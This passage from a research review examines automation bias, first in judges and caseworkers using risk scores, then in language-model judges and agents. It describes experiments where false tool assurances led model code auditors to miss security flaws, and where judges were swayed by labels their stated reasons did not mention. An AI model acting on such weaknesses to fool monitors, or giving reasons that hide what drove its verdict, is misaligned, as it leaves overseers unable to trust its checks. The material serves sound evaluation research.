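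The results are preliminary because these analyses cover only the first 12 of the 30 months in which the trial assigned cases. Imai and colleagues found hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men with high scores. The score had little effect on racial differences.

### Partial compliance in Virginia

Virginia introduced its risk score for nonviolent offenders across the state in July 2002, with a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk 25% so that they could be kept out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff, who were recommended for an alternative punishment, with defendants just above it, who were not. The two groups should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences at the cutoff is probably an effect of the recommendation.

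Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer, so the score clearly affected sentencing. But judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44% of the cases that received it, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. Prosecutors also influence these figures, since they negotiate many sentences through plea agreements.

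The overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. If low-risk defendants received lighter sentences because their box was ticked, others must have received heavier ones because theirs was empty, although the scheme never recommended that. Mammogram readers may treat a missing prompt similarly.

The same thing may have happened in reverse with a separate score for sex offenders, which could only recommend longer sentences. After its introduction, people convicted of rape became about 5 points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences fell by roughly 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Several judges told them they worried about the public reaction if someone they released committed another crime.

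The nonviolent score did not clearly reduce crime either. In the main estimate, the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

Part of the explanation is that judges tended to reject the advice when defendants were young, which courts have traditionally treated as a reason for leniency. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine points for having been in prison or jail as an adult five or more times. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with an actual rise of 4 percentage points.

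This would look like disuse, the neglect of helpful advice, if sentences were meant only to prevent crime. But if a sentence should also reflect how much the offender is to blame, the judges were correcting for something the score leaves out. The data cannot show which description is right, because that depends on what judges should be trying to achieve.

### A recommendation with no new prediction in Kentucky

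An official may follow a score because they trust its prediction or because they want the protection of official advice. A change in Kentucky law can help separate these two reasons. Judges there already had access to risk levels when a June 2011 law added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and the method of calculating the levels stayed the same.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the new law. Judges had been releasing 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and the law raised that figure by about 15 percentage points. The rate did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

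Some of the 15 points may be due to the risk levels rather than the recommendation. The law required judges to discuss the level with the court officer who telephoned them, who could previously leave it out. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright finds that the recommendation alone raised the rate of release without money bail for cases close to the cutoff by 30–40%, relative to a starting rate of only about 16%.

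A second check uses defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the risk level, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 points for this group too.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who gets the blame. In a simplified form of the paper's model, a judge requires money bail if:

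p × M > q × D

Here p is the chance that the defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released without money bail, and M is the harm to the judge's reputation if that happens. The chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail is q, and D is the weight the judge gives to jailing someone. If p is 0.2, q is 0.5, M is 3 and D is 1, then pM is 0.6 and qD is 0.5, so the judge requires money bail. If the legislature's recommendation shifts some of the blame away from the judge and lowers M to 2, pM falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the estimated risk, p, is still 0.2.

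This judge may not fit the definition of automation bias, because someone can examine all the evidence and still follow the advice to protect their career. A warning to check the score more carefully would therefore do little for a judge who has already checked it. But the protection had limits. After an increase of 15 points from 31%, judges still required money bail in roughly half the cases where the state recommended against it.

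### Caseworkers and scores that were wrong

None of these court studies compares responses to correct and incorrect scores. A software fault in Allegheny County made that comparison possible for a child-welfare hotline, where workers decide whether to investigate each report. From August 2016, they saw a score, calculated from government records, that estimated the risk of later harm. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced.

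*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived, leaving out cases that the law required workers to investigate. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but their choices shifted towards reports with high scores after the tool arrived. Among reports that qualified for the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

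The workers did not follow the wrong scores blindly, which is clearest in reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if workers had relied only on the displayed score. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever their displayed score.

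The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. So they were more sceptical of the mistaken labels, even though rejecting one required a supervisor's approval. Some investigations of mislabelled reports may be commission errors, where a worker investigated needlessly because of the label. Other mislabelled reports may have been worrying enough to investigate anyway, since the fault often changed the score only slightly. At lower displayed scores, workers did not discount overestimates as clearly.

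The "true" score in this analysis is only the score the model would have produced with the right data, and it can still be wrong about a family. The investigations provide a partial check. In the 11–15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they investigated, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, but it covers only the families they chose to investigate, so the selective labels problem remains.

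De-Arteaga and colleagues think that two things helped the workers. They could hear the call and look up the original records, which were often correct when the score's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Newer staff might do worse, but the study did not compare them with experienced staff.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where human errors had distorted the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. The hotline workers, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low.

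### Do people follow a score more when it fits a stereotype?

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc proposed the idea after experiments in which either an algorithm or a human expert gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

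A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The null result is evidence against the idea that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert in this task. It does not show that they used the advice well, since they could have trusted both too much, and equally so. An algorithm may still do more harm than one biased adviser if thousands of officials receive its scores.

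Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach looked for selective adherence in hiring. They asked 260 German speakers, most of whom had no experience in human resources, to review eight applicants for each of two technology jobs. A simulated algorithm had given every applicant a score out of 100, which participants could change. In the biased condition, Turkish applicants received scores about 10% lower than equally qualified German applicants, while in the other condition their scores were nearly equal.

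Participants made larger corrections when the algorithm was biased, averaging 11.8 points across the eight applicants compared with 9.5 when it was not. The difference was small but statistically significant. For the manager's job, they raised one Turkish applicant's score by an average of 4.7 points in the biased condition and 0.8 in the other. They did not correct the second Turkish applicant's score significantly more in the biased condition. Participants therefore corrected part of the bias, but about 60% of those in the biased condition did not report any when the researchers asked directly.

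Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found almost no evidence of selective adherence. They correlated three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of participants' corrections for each job. Only one of the six correlations was significant, at r = −0.156, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in corrections. With six tests, one result this strong (p = 0.012) could well be due to chance. The measure of corrections was also crude, because it added up changes to all eight applicants, whether upwards or downwards. However, participants with more negative attitudes were less likely to notice the bias.

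Field evidence on selective adherence is also mixed. In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, and racial differences in sentencing grew. Across the whole state, Stevenson and Doleac found no such growth, though their estimates could not exclude a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that hotline workers followed the mandatory label less for one race or for wealthier neighbourhoods. Selective adherence seems possible in some settings, but there is too little evidence to call it a general habit.

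The International AI Safety Report (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions. Evidence from courts and welfare offices also shows that the same officials can rely on a score in one type of case and reject it in another. In Dane County, scores had a measurable influence that almost disappeared in the average across all cases. A test of any evaluator, human or machine, could miss over-reliance in the same way if it reported only an overall rate. It needs to separate advice that is too harsh from advice that is too lenient, and to allow for evaluators that ignore good advice.

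## Why do people over-rely on aids, and could the same causes act in a model?

People over-rely on aids partly because they want to save effort, are paying attention to something else, or feel less responsible for a decision they share, and partly because the aid has usually been right. Only some of these causes can apply to a language model. A model does not get tired, and one that starts each case afresh cannot learn from an aid's past mistakes. But a model can adopt a wrong answer because the prompt proposes it, and the label on the answer affects how often this happens.

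### Effort and attention

The simplest explanation of automation bias is that following a good aid usually gives the right result with less time and effort than checking it. If this were the main cause, people would follow wrong advice more often when they had more to do. The experiments described earlier give little support for that. Interruptions and longer drug lists did not detectably change automation bias among the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, and time pressure did not make the pathology experts in Aubreville's experiment abandon correct judgements more often. However, these experiments varied how busy people were, not how hard the advice was to check, so effort may still matter.

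A second explanation is that other tasks take up people's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who is steering by hand while an automated system monitors the gauges will tend to neglect the gauges. This explains omission errors well, but it is a weaker explanation of why people who look at contrary evidence still follow the aid. Yan Chen's eye-tracking results also suggest that less thorough searching may be only part of the explanation.

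Neither explanation carries over to a model unchanged. A model doesn't tire, so it processes the thousandth case the same way as the first. It has a component called attention, which determines how strongly each part of the prompt affects the processing of other parts, but this has little in common with human attention.

The nearest counterpart to saving effort in a model is answering with little or no written reasoning first. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models problems to solve along with a proposed answer, which was often wrong. On physics and biology problems, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments) of working, but ten of the twelve wrote a median of 33 or fewer.

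Gemma-4-31B, a model from Google, was the exception. It adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the third of cases where it wrote the least working and 21% of the time in the third where it wrote the most. When it had to answer at once, the rate was 93%. The difference between 45% and 21% fits the idea that stopping early causes errors, but the model may write more on problems where mistakes are easier to spot. The comparison with immediate answers is better evidence because the researchers controlled whether the model could write any working.

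### Trust learned from experience

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People usually rely on aids they trust, but someone may trust an aid and have no time to switch it on. Problems arise when people trust a machine to do more than it can. In one case the paper describes, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

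People can base their trust in a machine on how well it has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. They can also base it on the machine's reputation or the category it belongs to. Lee and See describe research in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings. Gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) studied how an aid's reliability changes the way people use it. Participants in an air traffic control task detected conflicts between aircraft, either without an aid or with one that was right 75% or 95% of the time. Correct advice raised their accuracy and incorrect advice lowered it. Participants trusted the 95% aid more than the 75% aid, and it had larger effects on their choices and response times.

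The researchers then fitted an evidence-accumulation model, which treats a decision as a race. Evidence for each answer builds up, and the first answer to reach a threshold wins. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the threshold is 40 units and the display supplies 10 units per second for "no conflict" and 8 for "conflict". "No conflict" wins after four seconds. If wrong advice adds 4 units per second to "conflict", that answer wins instead, after about 3.3 seconds.

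In this example, the advice itself counts directly as evidence for the decision. An aid acts more like an adviser if people consider its advice but still accumulate their evidence from the display. According to the fitted model, Strickland and colleagues' participants mostly treated the 75% aid as an adviser, but accumulated evidence directly from the 95% aid's advice. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched decisions without an aid, so even advice they rejected had affected them.

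The researchers set the reliability of the aids, so the effect of reliability on people's choices is causal. The distinction between adviser and direct input is less certain because it is inferred from the pattern of choices and response times. The role of trust is even less certain because the evidence is a positive correlation between reported trust and direct accumulation.

A model judge that sees one case and one tool report can't learn from the tool's past performance unless the prompt includes a record of it. It can still respond to reputation, because its training text includes a great deal about calculators, experts and software. A prompt that calls a tool reliable could also influence it, much like the gossip about false alarms.

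### Shared responsibility

People may also check less because they feel that the aid, or whoever supplied it, shares responsibility for the result. The closest causal evidence comes from Kentucky, where a bail recommendation changed judges' decisions without adding a new prediction. But Albright attributes the change to the recommendation protecting judges from blame, which is different from judges leaving the checking to someone else.

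A model has learned from human text, so it could imitate the way people write when a colleague has already approved something, even though it has no career to protect. To test this, an experimenter would have to keep the aid the same and change only who is named in the prompt as responsible for the final verdict. None of the model experiments in this section does that, so the idea that shared responsibility has a counterpart in models is still a guess.

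### What a suggested answer does to a model

A suggested answer can affect a model in much the same way as advice that feeds directly into a person's decision. Kawada and Kellis first measured how likely each model was to give various answers without help. They then proposed an answer, either as the output of a tool or in a message from the user, and measured the change. In simplified form, they describe the result as:

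final log-odds = w × unaided log-odds + push from the suggestion

The log-odds are the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give the suggested answer than the correct one. The weight w is how much of its original preference the model keeps. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, w would be 1, and the evidence would be added to the model's original log-odds. Across nine models doing arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

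The value of w was also lower in every model when the suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, w was 0.44 for a tool's suggestion and 0.85 for a user's. If this model originally favours the correct answer by 1,000 to 1, that preference shrinks to about 21 to 1 when a tool suggests the wrong answer, and to about 355 to 1 when a user does. These figures don't include the suggestion's direct push towards the wrong answer, which is added afterwards.

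A weight below 1 can be reasonable, because a model that is overconfident in its own answers should discount them. But overconfidence would not explain why the discount depends on the source of the suggestion, since the model's own answer is equally good whoever makes the suggestion.

All nine models adopted wrong answers more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed 137" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is 137", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. This also counts against sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with users, as the whole explanation. If sycophancy were the main cause, the user's own belief should be especially persuasive. It may still contribute, because models also adopted answers that users merely asserted. All the models had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, so the study cannot show whether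 that training caused the effect. Comparing the same models before and after instruction tuning would be a better test.

There is stronger causal evidence that models defer to text in the prompt. Telling a Llama model that a wrong number in its prompt belonged to an unrelated problem reduced the rate at which it accepted the number from 86% to 33%. The model was therefore responding largely to the number's role as a proposed answer, not just to its presence. In seven models, blocking the internal route by which the number influenced later processing removed 39% to 71% of its effect. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a suggestion made the proposed answer much more prominent but barely suppressed the correct one. This differs from a person overlooking the right answer because their attention is elsewhere.

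But the preference for tools reversed in two of the Llama models when the analysis covered word problems, systems of equations and logic puzzles instead of arithmetic alone.

### Why better solvers can lose more

A wrong suggestion can help or harm a model, depending on how well the model would have done without it. On arithmetic problems that models almost never solved alone, a wrong suggestion close to the correct answer raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it started them near the right number. It cut the rate from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved, and from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved. Kawada and Kellis call this an analogue of automation bias. It also resembles the tentative finding that mammography software hindered the most skilled readers.

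Their formula for when a source is worth consulting is the break-even formula from the first section in another form:

break-even reliability = (A − B) / (C − B)

Here A is the model's accuracy without a suggestion, B its accuracy with a wrong one and C its accuracy with a correct one. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems alone, 30% with a wrong suggestion and 90% with a correct one. The source then has to be right more than half the time for its suggestions to raise the model's accuracy. If a better model solves 80% alone and the other figures stay the same, the threshold rises to 83%.

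So neither always consulting the source nor never consulting it was best at every level of competence. But if the source was right 80% of the time and the problems were spread evenly across the middle range of difficulty, always consulting it was better than never consulting it for all nine models.

Models were also more easily persuaded by mistakes they were already inclined to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but accepted comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. If the model that writes a reference answer tends to make the same mistakes as the judge, its errors will persuade the judge more than random ones would.

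### Checks that do not change the answer

A model may be able to detect that a suggestion is wrong and still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles that require setting variables to true or false so that every condition holds. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. When asked only to check wrong solutions, and allowed to write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of them. When asked to solve the same puzzles after being shown those solutions, each of the twelve adopted at least 93% of the ones it had rejected. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when checking and adopted every one when solving.

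This is weaker evidence against model judges than it looks. The models checked and solved the puzzles in separate runs, so they may not have checked anything while solving. That would match Jovchevski and colleagues' weak form of automation bias, in which the evidence is available but not used. Many models also could not solve the puzzles themselves. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% without help, so it rarely had a correct answer to use instead of the suggestion. A judge doesn't need a replacement answer, because it can simply mark a wrong one as wrong.

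Another experiment comes closer to the strong form, in which the evidence is present but has no effect. It used a quick check of the last digit in arithmetic problems. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so 138 cannot be right, though 137, which is also wrong, would pass. The researchers could read from the internal activity of both Llama-3.1-8B and the small Gemma-4-E4B whether a suggestion had the correct last digit. When they altered the activity carrying this signal by increasing amounts, Gemma's acceptance of suggestions rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's hardly changed. Llama's activity therefore contained information that could have exposed some wrong suggestions, but altering that activity had little effect on its answers. However, a readable signal is not necessarily a judgement that the suggestion is wrong, and the experiment covers only one simple check.

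### Do models trust algorithms more than people?

Whether models trust algorithms more than human experts has varied with the model and with how the experimenter asks. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared what models say about algorithms with what they choose. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. This resembles algorithm aversion, the human tendency to distrust algorithms even when they perform better.

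The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and an algorithm, together with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. This record was in the prompt, so a model could use it without remembering earlier cases. Most of the models favoured the algorithm, even though the human expert was the better predictor half the time. When the researchers presented both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the preference for the algorithm.

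In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the chance of betting on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical models.

| Models | Better predictor is the human | Better predictor is the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
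| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models used the record much better, and the remaining advantage for algorithms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Their stated trust had also changed. The average gap between the ratings was close to zero, though all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The 2024 pattern of stating more trust in humans but betting on algorithms therefore describes older models rather than language models in general.

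The bets also differ from most judging tasks because the models could see how often each predictor had been right. A judge with a single tool report usually has only the report's label and content, so better use of a visible record does not show that a model will be properly sceptical without one.

### Influences that judges do not mention

Labels can also affect a judge that gives no sign of having used them. Earlier research found that model judges may favour longer answers, answers in a particular position or their own writing. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested the effect of labels stating who wrote an answer and when. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, chose the better of two responses and gave a brief reason. The researchers swapped the labels between the responses without changing the text, so any systematic shift in the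 verdicts came from the labels.

The judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. For the stories, the table shows how many percentage points more often they picked the first response when it had the favoured label and the second had the other label than when the labels were swapped. It also shows how often their reasons mentioned the label.

| Favoured label / other label | Shift across the six judges | Reasons that mentioned the label |
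| --- | --- | --- |
| Written in 2025 / written in 1950 | 9 to 71 points | 0% to 5% |
| Human author / language model | 7 to 45 points | 0% to 1.5% |
| Educated author / uneducated author | 8 to 74 points | 1.5% to 13% |

Labels for the author's gender had no consistent effect. On the factual answers, some judges mentioned labels much more often, but these mentions didn't reliably indicate influence either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, though swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

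Marioriyad and colleagues treat all the labels as irrelevant, which is too strict in some cases, since a science answer from 1950 may well be out of date and expertise is some evidence of accuracy. The experiment also had no independent record of which response was better, so it measured changed verdicts rather than errors. A judge limited to a brief reason also has to leave things out. Even with these limitations, the written reasons are not a safe way to find out what influenced a verdict.

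The judges' preference for human authors is consistent with the extra weight that models gave to tools in arithmetic, because a calculator's result and a story by a language model are very different things, and both preferences match common opinion about them. Similarly, the models in Bo and colleagues' 2024 study gave lower trust ratings to an "LLM agent" than to an "algorithm", and higher ones to an "expert algorithm". A judge might therefore give a rubric less weight if the prompt said that a language model wrote it, and more if the prompt presented it as the output of a specialised tool, although these experiments did not test labels on rubrics.

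Kawada and Kellis provide causal evidence that a model's stated view of a suggestion can follow from its answer instead of guiding it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 60 arithmetic problems with suggested answers, and it adopted 28 of them. When they replaced part of its internal state with the state from runs where it had not adopted the suggestion, it adopted none. Asked before answering, the model called 58 of the 60 suggestions correct, with or without the replacement. Asked afterwards, it called 29 correct without the replacement and none with it.

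## Do model evaluators believe false reports from software tools?

Model evaluators sometimes believe false reports from software tools, mostly when the report is reassuring. In the closest test, language models that checked computer code for security flaws missed more flaws after reading false notes that the code was protected, while false warnings rarely misled them. When the researchers asked one of these models to check the notes, it identified most of the false ones of both kinds. Models that use tools to answer questions also repeat the tools' wrong results, sometimes after writing down the right answer.

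### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao asked models to decide whether a function, a short self-contained piece of a program, had a security flaw. Each pair of functions came from a real project, such as the Linux kernel, and consisted of a flawed version and the same function after programmers had fixed it. A good auditor calls the first version vulnerable and the second safe. The main set contained 187 pairs.

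The models received the code along with notes from an analyser the researchers built. For each risky operation, such as fetching an item from a list by its position, the notes listed the conditions guaranteed to hold at that point and any missing safeguard. One function used a number called pps_id as the position. Its flawed version accepted negative numbers, which point to memory outside the list, and the fix added a check to reject them.

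Liu and Gao falsified the notes in two ways. For flawed functions, they replaced the relevant warnings with false assurances. For pps_id, the false assurance was that line 12 checked for negative numbers, though line 12 contained only "return -1". For fixed functions, they wrote false warnings that a safeguard was missing. A model could detect either kind of false note by reading the function.

They compared verdicts under false notes with verdicts under true notes about the same operations. The table shows the results for one model, deepseek-chat, with counts calculated from the published rates.

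| | Flawed functions, false assurances | Fixed functions, false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of functions | 83 | 67 |
| Correct with true notes | 62 (75%) | 45 (67%) |
| Correct with false notes | 53 (64%) | 53 (79%) |
| Correct only with true notes | 10 | 0 |
| Correct only with false notes | 1 | 8 |

With false assurances, the model missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes and found only one that it had missed with them (p = 0.012). False alarms improved its accuracy. The model typically checked the operation named in the alarm, found the safeguard there and judged the function safe. It did so more often than when a true note listed the safeguard.

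The 11-point drop may overstate the effect of the false assurances. The true notes on a flawed function correctly warned of the flaw, so replacing them with false notes removed good advice as well as adding bad advice. Relevant true notes had raised this model's detection of flaws by about 6 points compared with no notes. That gain could be due to chance, but if it is real, the false assurances may have left the model only about 5 points below its unaided level. The 11-point drop is also not an override rate, because it is measured against answers given with true notes, not unaided answers.

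### How strongly each kind of note moves a verdict

Accuracy can hide a model's deference to the notes, because some models call code vulnerable much more readily than others. Without notes, deepseek-chat called 36% of functions vulnerable, while deepseek-flash, which reasoned before answering, called 69% vulnerable. If a model flags nearly everything, a false alarm can hardly make it flag more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in its own direction:

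Δas = share of flawed functions called safe with false assurances − share called safe with true notes

Δal = share of fixed functions called vulnerable with false alarms − share called vulnerable with true notes

A = Δas − Δal

A shift is positive when verdicts moved towards the false notes and negative when they moved away. The asymmetry, A, is positive when false assurances produce a larger shift than false alarms. If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal and A would be close to zero.

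In the deepseek-chat example, two of the ten missed functions received no verdict, so eight moved to "safe". One function moved the other way, so Δas is about 7/83, or 0.08. Eight fixed functions moved from "vulnerable" to "safe", so Δal is about −8/67, or −0.12. A is then 0.08 − (−0.12) = 0.20. This assumes that all the other answers contained a verdict.

Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from four model configurations, where A averaged 0.13. To test it on new data, they fixed their prediction and analysis before running seven more models. A averaged 0.16 across these models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of them. False assurances moved verdicts an average of 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them an average of 6 points away from "vulnerable". They published the registered plan only after collecting the data, so outsiders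 cannot verify its date.

Four of the seven new models detected significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances. Detection fell by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

Neither kind of false note affected kimi-k2.6, the exception among the new models. It called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes. Among the first four configurations, qwen-plus found 87% of flaws with false assurances and 88% with true notes, but on a later set of 300 pairs, false assurances cut its detection from 89% to 78%. On the same set, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points, which could be due to chance. When Liu and Gao combined all the sets they had run each model on, both had lost about 8 points. Differences between individual models in samples of this size may therefore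 be largely noise, and the pooled results deserve more weight.

### Did the models fail to look or fail to see?

The models' written answers suggest they checked alarms more often than assurances. After an assurance, models often repeated it as fact and moved on to another part of the code, which Liu and Gao describe as "a failure to look". In the main set, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. The true rates are probably higher, because the word-matching rule used to count disputes missed some of them.

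To find out whether the model could have done better, they gave deepseek-chat the notes again and asked it only to check each one against the code.

| Type of note | True notes the model called false | False notes the model called false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance | 2% | 76% |
| Alarm | 45% | 79% |

The model rejected false assurances about as often as false alarms, so it could catch most of the notes that might mislead it in an audit. It was better at telling true assurances from false ones than at telling true alarms from false ones, because it also rejected nearly half of the true alarms. Its resistance to false alarms therefore seems to come partly from a general scepticism about alarms. This scepticism could also lead to disuse, where the model dismisses a real warning.

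The case that the model fails to look is weaker for whole functions. A function could have several false notes, and one that the model checks but fails to reject may be enough to mislead it. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat rejected every false assurance in 36 and every false alarm in 48. Assurances can be harder to refute because the model may have to read the whole function to establish that no safeguard exists, while refuting an alarm requires finding one.

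The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations because the direction of a note also determines what kind of search would refute it. A cleaner comparison would use only functions where the model had rejected every false note when asked. If the model still accepted the assurances during an audit, difficulty could not be the reason.

In one variation, Liu and Gao printed the cited line of code next to each note, and the model still missed as many flaws. It had the contradiction in its prompt but did not use it, so "failure to check" may be a better description than failure to look.

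The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", so a model that accepted a false note was partly relying on the researchers' assurance. That assurance cannot easily explain the asymmetry, because it covered alarms as well. But the effect might be smaller without it.

There are other reasons not to apply the exact figures elsewhere. Real analysers word their reports differently from the study's notes and make different mistakes, and their false assurances may be harder to refute. The functions in the main set had at most 150 lines, and the models saw each one in isolation. All eleven configurations came from four Chinese companies, and only two of them used reasoning. The check on whether a model could refute the notes used only deepseek-chat.

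### When the report gives only a verdict

American models also respond to earlier reports, though not always in the expected direction. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from the same collection Liu and Gao used. They told the models that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", without giving reasons. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of code flagged with the "VULNERABLE" label minus the percentage flagged with the "SAFE" label.

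| Model | Flawed functions | Harmless counterparts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |

For each model, the two columns rose or fell together. The label changed how often the model flagged code but did not make it better at finding flaws. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 flagged more code after a "SAFE" label than after a "VULNERABLE" one. Mistral's reversal depended on the wording. When the prompt described the code as having passed or not passed security checks, the model flagged more of the code that had reportedly not passed.

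These results do not contradict the asymmetry that Liu and Gao found. The notes in their study concerned particular operations, which a model could check, whereas it could check a bare verdict only by repeating the whole audit. Comparing the "SAFE" and "VULNERABLE" labels directly also does not show which had more influence.

The experiment by Shahriar and colleagues is better evidence that labels influence models than that models over-rely on them. It varied the description of the code's author on the same functions, and only 49% to 55% of the functions that models flagged were flawed. Half the set was flawed, so random flagging would be right 50% of the time. Models that can barely tell flawed functions from the rest have few sound judgements for a label to change. The models also had to keep their explanations to ten words, which left little room to check the code in writing.

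### When a judge cannot see the error

A judge can accept a false answer because the tool's report leaves out the fact that would show the answer is wrong. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. One search tool returned at most 20 documents and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)", even when thousands matched, as with the 4,772 documents for 1920.

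Jeffries wrote false answers, such as a statement that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three model verifiers whether the tool's output supported them. For three types of missing information, the verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 judgements, but they rejected the same answers in all 90 when the tool's output included the missing facts.

The verifiers could have been more careful, because finding 20 documents does not prove that there are only 20. But they had no way to discover the other 4,752. In another test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that models had actually written and varied both the evidence and the question. Two verifiers judged each answer.

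| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted with the tool's output only | False answers accepted with the missing facts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking about correctness made a large difference when the facts were available but did not help when they were missing, so the main problem was missing evidence. A verifier told to judge only whether the tool's output supports an answer may reasonably ignore other facts, so many of the remaining acceptances may be correct under that narrow instruction.

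Judges also miss errors when their tools are right. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) tested a GPT-5.4 judge that could use chess software to check commentary on games. Human experts agreed with 83% to 94% of its decisions to flag a claim as wrong, but with only 14% to 57% of its decisions to accept one. The judge could still choose the wrong tool or misinterpret the result.

### Agents that repeat wrong results

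Models also adopt false tool results when they use tools to produce their own answers. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models as agents that could decide when to call a tool. The three tasks were to answer factual questions with web search, to summarise documents with the help of a sub-agent (a second model that reported on each document), and to solve arithmetic problems with a program that ran the agent's code.

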